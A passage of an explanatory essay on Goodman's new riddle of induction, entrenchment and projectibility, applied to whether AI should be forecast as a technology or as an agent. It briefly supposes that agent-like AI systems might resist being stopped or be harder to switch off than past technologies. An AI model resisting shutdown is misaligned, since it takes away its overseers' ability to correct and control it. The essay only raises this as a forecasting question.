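# Goodman's entrenchment criterion and which predicates can be projected onto advanced AI

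## The grue problem and why the choice of predicate matters

The grue problem, or new riddle of induction, is a puzzle about prediction that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) set out in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman showed that the same evidence can support contradictory predictions, and that the choice between them depends on the predicates used to describe the evidence. Predicates are words or phrases that are true of some things and not of others, such as "green", "emerald" and "technology". Goodman's best-known examples are emeralds. He did not apply the problem to artificial intelligence, but much the same difficulty arises in forecasts about AI.

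Some AI systems write software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the system plans the work, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Such a system is a technology, since people built it and use it to get work done. Many people would also call it an agent, meaning a system whose behaviour we can predict well by ascribing to it goals and beliefs about how to reach them. If both descriptions are true, a forecaster could start from either. One who starts from "technology" will use steam engines, electric motors and telephones as precedents. These took decades to spread, people learned to use and regulate them along the way, and none of them tried to stop its operator from shutting it down. The precedents for "agent" are people, animals and perhaps companies, which often pursue their ends unsupervised and often resist being stopped. The two forecasters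 will therefore expect different things of the system even if they agree on every fact about it.

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster draws a prediction about a new case, and the difficulty of choosing one is much older than AI. According to the encyclopedia article *Reference class problem*, the logician John Venn observed in 1876 that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so might belong to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". Venn's example was the probability that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Records of Englishmen aged fifty give one answer and records of consumptives give another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable figures exist. That advice gives little help with an AI system, which could be classed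 as a technology or as an agent. Neither class contains the other, and hardly anything with a long history belongs to both. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, an article from 2025, argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what the arrival of advanced AI looks more like.

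Goodman's argument shows that agreeing on the class does not end the trouble. The argument starts from an older problem about whether past cases support any prediction at all.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's reply

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what entitles anyone to expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing because earlier loaves were. The inference seems to need the extra assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume could find only two kinds of argument for this assumption, and neither works. Pure logic cannot establish it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can imagine without absurdity something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes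 of salt. Every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support the assumption is, in Hume's phrase, "going in a circle". Hume did not advise anyone to stop making these inferences, which, as Henderson explains, he traced to custom, the habit of expecting what has regularly followed before.

Goodman thought that Hume was broadly right and that the demand for a further justification of induction was a mistake. He argued that deduction is in the same position. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they can justify the rules only by showing that they fit the deductions people accept on reflection. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous, because people amend a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they trust more.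 He proposed that inductive rules are justified in the same way and that no further justification is available. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Not everyone accepts this. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, separates two readings of Goodman. The weaker treats the mutual adjustment as a method for arriving at good rules, while the stronger holds that being justified is nothing more than having come through that adjustment. The stronger reading is hard to defend. A gambler who expects red at roulette after a long run of black, and who sincerely accepts a general rule that says to expect it, has brought his rules and inferences into agreement but is still reasoning badly. Stephen Stich rejects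 reflective equilibrium altogether as a test of which ways of reasoning are better. The gambler example doesn't refute the weaker reading, which is enough to raise Goodman's riddle. The weaker reading also limits what one can expect from his solution, because a rule that fits our best inductive practice may still yield false predictions.

Goodman's next task was to write the rules down. An obvious candidate is that each instance of a generalization supports it. This rule fits a great deal of accepted practice, since finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to think that all copper does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) also gives a case where the rule fails. If one man in a room turns out to be a third son, nobody takes this as a reason to think that every man in the room is one, although "All men in this room are third sons" has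 the same grammatical form as "All pieces of copper conduct electricity". By Goodman's own procedure, the rule has to change. It should cover only lawlike generalizations, which draw support from their instances and also hold for things that might have been instances. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would conduct electricity, but a stranger who walked into the room would not thereby become a third son. It is hard to say which generalizations are lawlike without already knowing which ones their instances support.

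### Grue

Goodman invented a predicate to show how hard this is. Fix some time *t* in the future, say the first day of 2040. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Its partner, "bleen", swaps the colours. With *Ex* for "someone examines *x* before *t*", the definitions are:

$$\text{Grue}(x) \leftrightarrow (Ex \wedge \text{Green}(x)) \vee (\neg Ex \wedge \text{Blue}(x))$$

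$$\text{Bleen}(x) \leftrightarrow (Ex \wedge \text{Blue}(x)) \vee (\neg Ex \wedge \text{Green}(x))$$

For things that are green or blue, that leaves four possibilities:

| | The thing is green | The thing is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines it before *t* | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examines it before *t* | bleen | grue |

Suppose that gemologists have examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and found every one green. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) sets out what looks like a good inductive argument: emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on up to emerald 1,000, so all emeralds are green. But each of these emeralds is also grue by definition, because it is green and was examined before *t*. We can therefore replace "green" with "grue" in every premise without making any of them false, which gives a parallel argument that all emeralds are grue. Each generalization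 has a thousand instances in its favour and none against it, so if support depends only on instances, the two are equally well supported.

If all emeralds are green, an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The same thousand observations therefore support two predictions that cannot both be true.

Collecting more emeralds before *t* does not help, because each new green one is an instance of both hypotheses. Waiting until *t* has passed helps only a little. A green emerald first examined in 2040 refutes this particular hypothesis, but not the one with *t* set at 2041, or those with later dates. With a suitable predicate, the same evidence can be made to support any prediction, including one that is not about colour. Timothy Chow's collection of definitions from the various editions of Goodman's book includes "grund", which applies to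 things examined up to *t* that are green and to all other things that are round. The thousand green emeralds are all grund, so projecting "grund" onto the rest means expecting later emeralds to be round.

The Uniformity Principle gives no reason to prefer green to grue, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is perfectly uniform with respect to grue. Anyone who says that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones has to add in which respect, which is the question at issue. Hume's appeal to custom has the same gap. People form the habit of expecting green and not grue, although they have experienced as many cases of one as of the other, and custom does not explain why habits form around some predicates and not others.

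### Grue things do not change colour

Under Goodman's definition, a grue emerald doesn't have to change color. If all emeralds were grue, the ones people examined before *t* would be green and stay green, and the others would be blue and would always have been blue. Popular accounts often get this wrong. *Nelson Goodman and the Grue Paradox* (Bush, 2016) defines grue as "green before the year 2100 and blue afterwards", which suggests that a grue emerald turns blue in 2100. Chow quotes a later correction in which Goodman denies that a thing has to change from green to blue to remain grue. In the same passage, Goodman allows that one can define a different "grue" for temporal slices of objects, on which a single stone could change, and he thinks basically the same riddle arises.

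The misreading matters because it invites the easy reply that chemistry gives us good reason to think stones do not change colour overnight. On the correct definition, no stone changes colour. Under the grue hypothesis, the sample differs from the rest of its kind, which is a familiar reason for a forecast to fail. This version is also more useful for thinking about AI. Forecasts based on the systems tested so far can go wrong simply because those systems differ in the relevant respect from untested ones, without any dramatic event on a particular date.

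### Why it does not help that "grue" mentions a time

Most people's first response to the riddle is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it, whereas "green" simply describes how a thing looks. One could then bar predicates with a built-in time or place from induction. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, suggested a similar rule in 1947. The rule would exclude both "grue" and "man in this room", so it also handles the third sons example.

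Goodman's answer was to run the definitions backwards. Imagine people whose language has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words, and who learn them as English speakers learn "green" and "blue". To explain the English word "green" to them, one would have to say something like this:

$$\text{Green}(x) \leftrightarrow (Ex \wedge \text{Grue}(x)) \vee (\neg Ex \wedge \text{Bleen}(x))$$

As the table above confirms, a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. To speakers who start with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word with a date in it, so a rule against such words would tell them to predict that the next emerald will be grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactical properties. Whether a predicate mentions a time therefore depends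 on the language one starts with, and the rule gives speakers of the two languages opposite advice.

The symmetry argument shows that the form of a definition cannot explain why "green" is a better guide to the next emerald than "grue" is. It does not show that the two are equally good guides, and Goodman never thought they were. Some philosophers have looked for the explanation in nature, while Goodman looked for it in the history of language. People have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, a difference he called entrenchment. The argument also gives a reason to question the common impression that "technology" is the neutral word for an AI system while "agent" brings a theory with it. That impression may reflect only the vocabulary a speaker grew up with.

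### When a predicate applies and when it supports a prediction

Unlike "grue", nobody invented "technology" or "agent" to make trouble, and both words were in use long before there was any AI to describe. The emerald case also keeps the class of things fixed and varies the property ascribed to them, while the dispute about AI starts with which class to use. But Goodman also had examples that vary the class, such as "emerose", which Chow also reproduces. It applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is green, so if one projects this onto future emeroses, one should expect green roses. Those roses are emeroses by definition, but the unbroken record of green emeroses has no bearing on them, because all of it comes from emeralds.

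Ordinary words can fail in the same way. Finding that one man in this room is a third son gives us no reason to predict that the next man in the room is one too, though the description "man in this room" is true of both. Goodman held that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but that the wrong one makes an induction invalid even when its conclusion happens to be true. So when a forecast starts from a description, the predicate must apply to the thing, and past cases under that predicate must support the particular prediction about further cases.

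Much of the argument over what AI "really is" concerns only whether a predicate such as "technology" or "agent" applies to it. An AI system is a technology, but it does not follow that it will spread as slowly as electric motors did, or that its operators will be able to switch it off as easily. To support those predictions, the record of past technologies would have to bear on AI as the first thousand emeralds bear on the color of the next emerald, not as they bear on the color of a rose. The same is true of "agent", even if everyone agreed that the word fits. A predicate may also support some predictions and not others. That a thing is copper is good evidence about how it conducts electricity but no evidence about who owns it. Similarly, "technology" might support a forecast of how quickly businesses will adopt an AI system but not a forecast of what the system will do when unsupervised.

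## How Goodman's rules decide between conflicting predictions

Goodman gives his solution in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Years earlier, in a 1947 letter to the philosophers Morton White and W. V. Quine, he admitted that he could not define projectibility, but said of any given predicate that "(usually) I can tell you whether it is projectible or not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He was looking for a rule that would give the answers he and most other people already gave.

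The thousand observations of emeralds fit "green" and "grue" equally well, so no rule could produce those answers from the observations alone. Goodman therefore also used facts about which generalizations people had adopted in the past and how they had worded them.

### Which hypotheses are still in play

The rules deal with hypotheses of the form "All A are B", where A is the antecedent predicate and B the consequent predicate. Whether such a hypothesis is supported, violated or exhausted depends on the evidence so far. One example is "All the eggs in this carton are fresh". Before anyone opens an egg, there is no evidence for or against it. Once a cook has opened two eggs and found them fresh, the hypothesis is supported. If the third egg is rotten, the hypothesis is violated, and it stays violated however many good eggs follow. Once the cook has opened all twelve, the hypothesis is exhausted,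 because no egg is left to make a prediction about.

To project a hypothesis is to adopt it while it is supported, not violated and not yet exhausted. Suppose the hypothesis is that all twelve eggs in a carton are fresh. Someone who adopts it before opening any egg is guessing, because nothing supports it yet. Finding a rotten egg violates the hypothesis, and opening all twelve exhausts it, so adopting it after either isn't projection. Adopting a hypothesis means accepting it in preference to the alternatives, not just mentioning it or wondering about it.

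Goodman writes that a projected hypothesis "need not be true, or lawlike, or even reasonable". At this stage he is recording which hypotheses people have in fact projected, and he considers later which ones they ought to have projected.

Goodman first eliminates every hypothesis that is unsupported, violated or exhausted. This rules out "All emeralds are blue". It also rules out "All emeralds are grue" if *t* is in the past and someone has examined a new green emerald since then. But if *t* is the first day of 2040, "All emeralds are grue" and "All emeralds are green" both remain.

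### Entrenchment

Goodman chooses between the two hypotheses by comparing how entrenched their predicates are. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected hypotheses that contain it, and "green" has appeared in far more of these hypotheses than "grue".

Goodman measures a predicate's entrenchment by how often people have projected it, not by how often those projections succeeded. Evidence that violates a hypothesis therefore eliminates that hypothesis without making its predicates less entrenched. For centuries Europeans projected "All swans are white", until Dutch sailors met black swans in Australia in 1697. The first round of elimination now removes the hypothesis, but every earlier projection of it still counts towards the entrenchment of "swan" and "white". Similarly, if generations of astrologers projected hypotheses about people born under Aries, they entrenched "born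 under Aries" to some degree, even if their predictions failed.

Entrenchment is easy to mistake for a count of successful projections, because success seems the more sensible thing to count. Counting successes would not by itself have solved the riddle, since up to *t* a person who had projected "grue" wherever others projected "green" would have been right just as often. The two predicates have different records because people actually projected "green" and not "grue", and a count of successes would also depend on that fact. The main objection to the theory is that this history may not deserve any authority, and that we may merely have been lucky in our words.

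Entrenchment is also different from familiarity. People may use a word often but seldom use it in generalizations they adopt on evidence. "Thing on my desk" is familiar, but people rarely examine three things on a desk and form a view about the rest. For Goodman, even a new word may be very well entrenched, because entrenchment strictly belongs to a predicate's extension, the class of things it is true of. If a chemist starts writing "Cu" for "copper", the symbol immediately has the old word's whole record of use in such generalizations, and so do the translations *cuivre* and *Kupfer*.

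The same principle can also show that a predicate is less entrenched than the history of its word suggests. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations. Generalizations projected about computers in that sense add to the entrenchment of the class of human calculators, not the class of machines. Anyone who wants to credit a predicate with a long history therefore has to check that earlier users applied it to the same things.

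That check can be hard, since nobody can inspect the whole extension of "green" or "copper". Goodman had considered a similar difficulty in his work on meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. He thought that induction or even conjecture can settle whether two predicates share an extension, without a complete list of the things they are true of. Induction can be used to apply a rule about induction because Goodman never claimed to build inductive practice from nothing, and a rule that describes the practice can draw on parts of it that are not in dispute.

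Goodman relies only on differences in entrenchment that are obvious without counting past projections. "Green" is clearly better entrenched than "grue", but it would be pointless to ask whether "green" is better entrenched than "blue". Where the difference is small or uncertain, the rule treats the two predicates as equally entrenched. The rule therefore settles fewer conflicts than it may seem to, but it also keeps new predicates from always losing to slightly older ones.

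Goodman compares two hypotheses by comparing their antecedent predicates with each other and their consequent predicates with each other. A hypothesis is better entrenched than its rival if one of its predicates is clearly better entrenched than the rival's and the other is no less entrenched. If each hypothesis is ahead on one predicate, neither is better entrenched overall, so a well-entrenched consequent can't make up for a poorly entrenched antecedent.

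### Conflict, override and the three verdicts

Entrenchment matters only where hypotheses conflict. In Goodman's sense, two hypotheses conflict if neither follows from the other and they ascribe to the same thing two predicates, only one of which actually applies to it. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" conflict over any emerald first examined after *t*, because no such emerald is both green and grue.

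The definition is a little wider than logical contradiction. An example is again "All emeralds are grund", where "grund" is true of green things examined up to *t* and of round things otherwise. This hypothesis doesn't contradict "All emeralds are green", because a later emerald could be both green and round. But the two conflict if someone digs up a green emerald after *t* that is not round, since "green" applies to it and "grund" doesn't. The clause about one hypothesis following from another keeps a claim from counting as a rival of a stronger claim that implies it. "All emeralds are green" follows from "All emeralds are green and hard", so the two don't conflict, even though a soft green emerald would refute only the second.

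In the first edition of 1955 Goodman used several rules to decide conflicts. Critics were slow to examine them. When Howard Kahane argued in 1965, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, that the theory did not solve the riddle, he remarked that very little had been written about it. In 1970 Goodman published a simpler version together with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, under the title *An Improvement in the Theory of Projectibility*, and he took it over into the later editions of his book. It replaces the earlier rules with a single relation, which he calls overriding. Among hypotheses that have survived the first round of elimination, write $H \perp K$ for "*H* and *K* conflict" and $H \succ K$ for "*H* is clearly better entrenched than *K*". Then:

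$$H \text{ overrides } K \iff H \perp K,\; H \succ K,\; \text{and there is no } L \text{ such that } L \perp H \text{ and } L \succ H$$

In words, *H* overrides *K* if it conflicts with *K*, is clearly better entrenched, and does not itself conflict with anything better entrenched still. Goodman then has three verdicts:

- A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.
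- It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- It is nonprojectible if it and some conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" share an antecedent, so we compare their consequents, and "green" is much better entrenched than "grue". Since nothing better entrenched conflicts with "All emeralds are green", it overrides "All emeralds are grue", which is therefore unprojectible. The same comparison rules out the versions of "grue" with *t* in 2041, 2042 and so on, because no one has projected those either. This is better than waiting for the evidence, which can refute these hypotheses only one at a time.

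Goodman's other example puts the strange predicate in the antecedent. An emeruby is either an emerald that someone examines before *t* or a ruby that nobody examines before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far is an emerald, and all of them are green, so "All emerubies are green" is supported and unviolated. It predicts that rubies first examined after *t* will be green. That conflicts with "All rubies are red", which is well supported by the rubies examined so far. The consequents "green" and "red" are about equally well entrenched, so the choice depends on the antecedents. People have made many generalizations about rubies and none about emerubies, so "All rubies are red" overrides "All emerubies are green".

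Goodman's rules apply to whole hypotheses, so even "green", which is as well entrenched as any colour word, can appear in an unprojectible hypothesis, as it does here. Calling a predicate projectible, as Goodman did in the 1947 letter, is shorthand for saying that the hypotheses one has in mind that use it are projectible. Other hypotheses that use the same predicate may not be.

Goodman's rule can also keep a hypothesis whose predicates are strange, as a pair like those Donald Davidson used against him in 1966 shows. Let "gred" be true of things examined before *t* if they are green, and of all other things if they are red. Both predicates in "All emerubies are gred" are strange, but the hypothesis only means that the emeralds examined before *t* are green and the rubies examined later will be red, which everyone believes. A rule that banned strange predicates outright would reject it. Goodman's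 rule keeps it because of the last condition in the definition of overriding. "All emerubies are gred" conflicts with "All emerubies are green", which has the better entrenched consequent. But "All emerubies are green" also conflicts with "All rubies are red", which is better entrenched still, so it overrides nothing. Since it is itself overridden, it doesn't block "All emerubies are gred" either.

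Unlike the examples above, some conflicts end in a tie, even when all the predicates are old and ordinary. Suppose a forager has found that every mushroom with a ring on its stem is edible and every mushroom with white gills is poisonous, and she now finds her first mushroom with both features. Her two generalizations are each supported and neither is violated, but they conflict over this mushroom. None of the predicates is clearly better entrenched than its counterpart, so both hypotheses are nonprojectible, and she can't use Goodman's rule to predict whether the mushroom is edible. An AI system that counts as both a technology and an agent may put a forecaster in much the same position.

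New evidence can change a verdict. If a laboratory finds the forager's mushroom to be poisonous, the result violates "All mushrooms with a ring are edible", and her other generalization may then become projectible. New evidence can also raise a rival to a hypothesis that had none. "Projectible" therefore means only that, as things stand, a person may reasonably extend a generalization to new cases, not that the generalization is true. For example, "All swans are white" was presumably projectible in 1690, although it is false.

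### Hypotheses about proportions

The rules so far cover only generalizations without exceptions. Goodman left statistical hypotheses, such as "Nine in ten of these seeds will sprout", for later work. One dud violates "All the seeds will sprout", but "Nine in ten will sprout" is compatible with any finite run of duds, provided enough seeds remain. One would therefore have to replace violation with a judgement that the evidence has made the hypothesis too improbable, and set a threshold for that judgement. Support would also have to be redefined, because a single sprouting seed fits "Nine in ten will sprout" and "Eight in ten will sprout" almost equally well.

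The grue problem arises in the same way for statistical hypotheses. If 900 of the first 1,000 emeralds are green, then 900 are grue, and one can project either proportion onto the emeralds still to come. It seems natural to prefer the hypothesis with the better entrenched predicates here too, and doing so fits the spirit of Goodman's theory, though his rules do not strictly cover statistical hypotheses. Nearly all real forecasts are statistical, since few interesting generalizations about machines, firms or people hold without exception.

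### How new predicates get in

Goodman's rule favours words with a long record of use, but he says the theory must not exclude others merely for being new. He points out that new terms, such as the scientific term "is radioactive", come into use all the time.

New predicates can still be projected, partly because entrenchment only decides between conflicting predictions. Henri Becquerel noticed in 1896 that uranium salts darkened a photographic plate through black paper, and Marie and Pierre Curie introduced the word "radioactive" two years later. When physicists first projected "All uranium compounds are radioactive", the predicate "radioactive" had no record of past projections. But no established generalization predicted the opposite about the next sample, so physicists could project the new predicate, which then built up a record of its own. A new word for an old class, such as "Cu" for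 copper, is even easier to project because it has the whole record of the class from the start.

A predicate's own history of use is not quite enough to decide between conflicting predictions. For example, we can define a rival to "radioactive" that is true of things tested before 2040 if they are radioactive and of all other things if they are not. In 1898 the two predicates were equally new and had the same evidence behind them. If entrenchment came only from a predicate's own past, the hypothesis that uranium is radioactive would have tied with the hypothesis using the rival predicate, and both would have been nonprojectible. Every new scientific term would have the same problem when it was invented.

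Goodman's remedy is to let a predicate inherit entrenchment from its parents. A parent is a predicate that applies to classes, including the class of things the original predicate is true of. For example, "army division" applies to classes of soldiers, one of which is the soldiers in the 26th Division, so it is a parent of "soldier in the 26th Division". If a parent is well entrenched, the original predicate inherits some of that entrenchment. Perhaps nobody has ever projected a hypothesis about the soldiers of the 26th Division, but people have projected many about army divisions in general, so "soldier in the 26th Division" already has some entrenchment.

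Goodman mentions radioactivity only as an example of a new predicate, but his rules can be applied to it as follows. By 1898 chemists and physicists had a long record of generalizing about classes of substances that share a physical property, such as magnetic or combustible substances. Radioactive things form another such class. The twin's class combines tested things that give off rays with untested things that do not, and nobody had ever projected generalizations about classes put together in that way. "Radioactive" therefore inherits a good deal of entrenchment, and its twin inherits almost none. A critic can object that the members of the twin's class do share a property, namely the one the twin names. Goodman would answer, as he did about green, that what matters is which classes people have in fact grouped and projected together, and that record clearly favors "radioactive".

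Inheritance makes the theory more permissive but harder to apply. Any predicate has many parents, some well entrenched and some not, and Goodman offers no method for adding up the entrenchment it inherits from each. As with earned entrenchment, he relies on the differences being obvious.

### Overhypotheses

Some projectible hypotheses deserve more confidence than others. Goodman accounted for these differences with what he called overhypotheses, which he illustrated with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, though the colour varies from bag to bag. He then draws one red marble from a new bag, bag B. One marble by itself is very little evidence about a whole bag, but most people would now be fairly confident that all the marbles in bag B are red.

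Suppose each bag emptied so far from a stack held marbles of a single colour, and one marble drawn from bag B is red. The prediction "All the marbles in bag B are red" then relies on a more general hypothesis, "Every bagful in this stack is uniform in colour". The general hypothesis is a positive overhypothesis of the specific one because its predicates are parents of the specific one's predicates. "Bagful in this stack" applies to the class of marbles in bag B, and "uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things. Evidence for the overhypothesis therefore strengthens the prediction about bag B. If the earlier bags had all held marbles of several colours, they would have supported a negative overhypothesis, "Every bagful in this stack is mixed in colour", and one red marble would have been very weak evidence that the rest of bag B was red.

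The third-son example fits here as well. Once we find one third son, "All men in this room are third sons" is supported and unviolated, and it is hard to name a well-entrenched rival that overrides it. But everybody knows that men who happen to be in a room together usually differ in birth order. That knowledge works like a negative overhypothesis, and it explains why finding one third son is no evidence about the next man. By contrast, samples of a single metal have generally turned out alike in whether they conduct electricity, so a test on one piece of copper is good evidence about the others.

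Overhypotheses contain predicates too, so Goodman's theory needs entrenchment at this level as much as at the level of individual marbles. His example is the invented predicate "bagleet", which is true of every naval fleet and also of bag B. Suppose that in each fleet examined so far, all the ships are the same colour. Then "Every bagleet is uniform in colour" has a lot of support, all of it from ships, and would seem to strengthen the claim that bag B contains only red marbles. Goodman explains that it shouldn't, because "bagleet" is so poorly entrenched that an overhypothesis built on it carries almost no weight.

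### Putting numbers on the marbles

Goodman did not attach probabilities to any of this. Half a century later, the cognitive scientists Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum turned the marble example into a statistical model in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007). They use "overhypothesis" more loosely than he did, for any abstract knowledge that limits which specific hypotheses a learner considers. The account below is therefore a later reconstruction of his idea, in the simplest case, where marbles come in two colours that are equally common across the stack.

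Let $\theta$ be the share of red marbles in a bag. Before drawing from it, a person has some expectation about $\theta$, which the model represents by a Beta distribution with a single parameter *a*:

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}$$

If *a* is much smaller than 1, most of the probability lies near 0 and near 1, so nearly every bag is almost all one colour. If *a* is large, the probability gathers around one half, and most bags are well mixed. The parameter thus plays the part of Goodman's overhypothesis. Drawing one red marble multiplies the distribution by $\theta$, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters $a+1$ and $a$. Its mean is the probability that the next marble from the same bag is red:

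$$P(\text{next is red} \mid \text{one red}) = \frac{1+a}{1+2a}$$

After *n* red marbles in a row the formula becomes $(n+a)/(n+2a)$. Some values:

| *a* | What the bags are like | Next is red, after one red | Next is red, after five reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly uniform | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | leaning towards uniform | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1 | every share of red equally likely | 0.67 | 0.86 |
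| 10 | well mixed | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The draw in the third column is a single red marble in every row, but depending on *a*, it is either strong evidence about the rest of the bag or almost none. Someone who knows that the bags are nearly uniform becomes as confident after one red marble as someone with well-mixed bags would after drawing a hundred in a row.

A person who doesn't know *a* can learn it from earlier bags. Suppose she thinks *a* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. Two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.92 if *a* is 0.1 and 0.52 if *a* is 10, so after drawing one red marble from a new bag, she gives the next a probability of 0.72 of being red. Now suppose she had first drawn two marbles from each of ten other bags, and every pair had matched. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of uniform bags (*a* = 0.1) by 1.75, so after ten pairs the odds are about 269 to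 1. One red marble from the new bag then raises her probability that the next is red to nearly 0.92, because the earlier pairs taught her how uniform bags tend to be, though not which colour this one holds.

If one of the ten pairs had been mixed, the odds would still be about 27 to 1 and her prediction about 0.90. Goodman's own rules are stricter, because one mixed bag violates "Every bagful in this stack is uniform in colour" and rules out that hypothesis. In this respect, the model supplies some of the statistics that Goodman left out.

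Kemp and colleagues let their model learn from a range of possible values instead of just two. They gave it twenty marbles from each of twenty bags, ten all black and ten all white, and then one black marble from a new bag. The model's expected share of black marbles in the new bag was 0.99. A version that could not learn about bags in general, because they had fixed the equivalent of *a* at 0.5, gave 0.75, the value in the table. They also found that, for a fixed number of draws, the best way to learn whether bags are uniform is to take two marbles from each of as many bags as possible. Sixty-four draws from sixty-four different bags are useless for this, since no two marbles come from the same bag.

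Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and others, which Kemp and colleagues use as a test case, participants imagined visiting an island and meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate of how many were obese. When asked why, they often said that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour but differ in weight. The first claim is in effect a positive overhypothesis and the second a negative one. Goodman wanted his rules to fit the way people actually reason, so findings like this support including overhypotheses in them.

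However, the model does not replace entrenchment. Its creators say that it cannot produce overhypotheses "out of thin air", so someone has to supply the top-level assumptions. Someone also has to choose what it counts. A marble is "blite" if it is black and someone draws it before *t*, or if it is white and nobody does. It is "whack" in the reverse case. Every black marble drawn so far is blite and every white one is whack, so the twenty bags are as uniform in these terms as they are in colour. Given the same data under these labels, the model again gives 0.99, but for the prediction that the marbles left in the new bag are blite. For marbles first drawn after *t*, that means white. The predictions differ only because someone chose "black" or "blite" before the counting began.

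## Objections to entrenchment and rival accounts of projectibility

Under Goodman's rules, "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because people have projected "green" in the past and have not projected "grue". Many philosophers think this fact is too accidental to support a prediction. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have perhaps taken Goodman's solution less seriously than any other, although few have argued against it rigorously. The existing arguments fall into three groups and vary considerably in strength.

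### Whether we were just lucky

If our ancestors had happened to project "grue" instead of "green", "grue" would now be better entrenched, and Goodman's rule would entitle people to expect blue emeralds after *t*. The emeralds still in the ground would be the same colour as they are now, so either those people or we would be wrong, and nothing in the rule ensures that it would be them.

Goodman did not think this showed a fault. He wrote that the well entrenched predicates "have thereby become the right ones". He recognised no standard beyond accepted practice, so the people who project "grue" would be reasoning validly by the standards of their own practice, even if their prediction turned out to be false.

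Whether that is a good answer depends on what one wanted from Goodman. Dorst distinguishes saying which inductions people accept from justifying them, and Goodman tried to do only the first. Entrenchment may correctly describe accepted practice even if the practice began by chance. Someone who has to act on a forecast also wants a reason to think it will come true. But if Hume was right, no account can guarantee that it will, so Goodman's rivals only have to offer a better reason than he does.

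A defender of Goodman can at least explain why "grue" never caught on. Anyone who had projected a version of "grue" with *t* set at 1700, 1800 or 1900 would have expected blue emeralds after that date and would have been wrong. Such predicates therefore had little chance of becoming entrenched, and the record that favours "green" is not pure accident. But this doesn't show that the version with *t* set at 2040 will fail too. That conclusion requires projecting from the earlier dates to the later one, and "Such predicates always fail" has a grue-like rival, "Such predicates fail if their date is before 2040 and succeed otherwise".

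### Whether the rules give the wrong verdicts

Other critics accepted Goodman's aim but argued that his rules fail to achieve it. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), Kahane set out to give one kind of counterexample to the whole theory and another to particular parts of it. Robert Ackermann replied, and Kahane answered that nobody could make Goodman's notion of conflict clear and that both proposed repairs to the second of the original rules were too strong. In *Discussion: Conflict and Decision* (1967), Ackermann agreed that these were the points to settle. Goodman's 1970 simplification removed the separate rules, but one hypothesis could still override another only if the two conflicted, so the objection about conflict still applied.

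Andrzej Zabludowski began a second round of debate over the theory in 1974, and *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* appeared in 1975. Goodman and Joseph Ullian wrote several replies, and Zabludowski was still attacking the theory in 1982. Dorst admires both sides and does not say which one won.

One can make trouble for the 1970 rules without inventing any words. Imagine a naturalist who has seen thousands of ravens in Europe, all of them black. She has also made one winter trip to the Arctic, where she saw polar bears, foxes and hares, all of them white. She now has two hypotheses:

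- All ravens are black.
- All Arctic animals are white.

Both hypotheses are supported, neither is violated, and she has not examined every raven or every Arctic animal. Suppose some ravens live in the Arctic and she has not seen any of them. The hypotheses then conflict over those birds, which cannot be both black and white. None of the predicates is clearly better entrenched than its counterpart. So unless a better entrenched hypothesis is also involved, the two tie and both are nonprojectible, like the forager's generalizations about mushrooms.

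This answer is wrong, because almost anyone would expect an Arctic raven to be black. Since Goodman's verdicts apply to whole hypotheses, a tie over a few Arctic birds also wrongly prevents the naturalist from projecting "All ravens are black" onto the next raven she sees in London.

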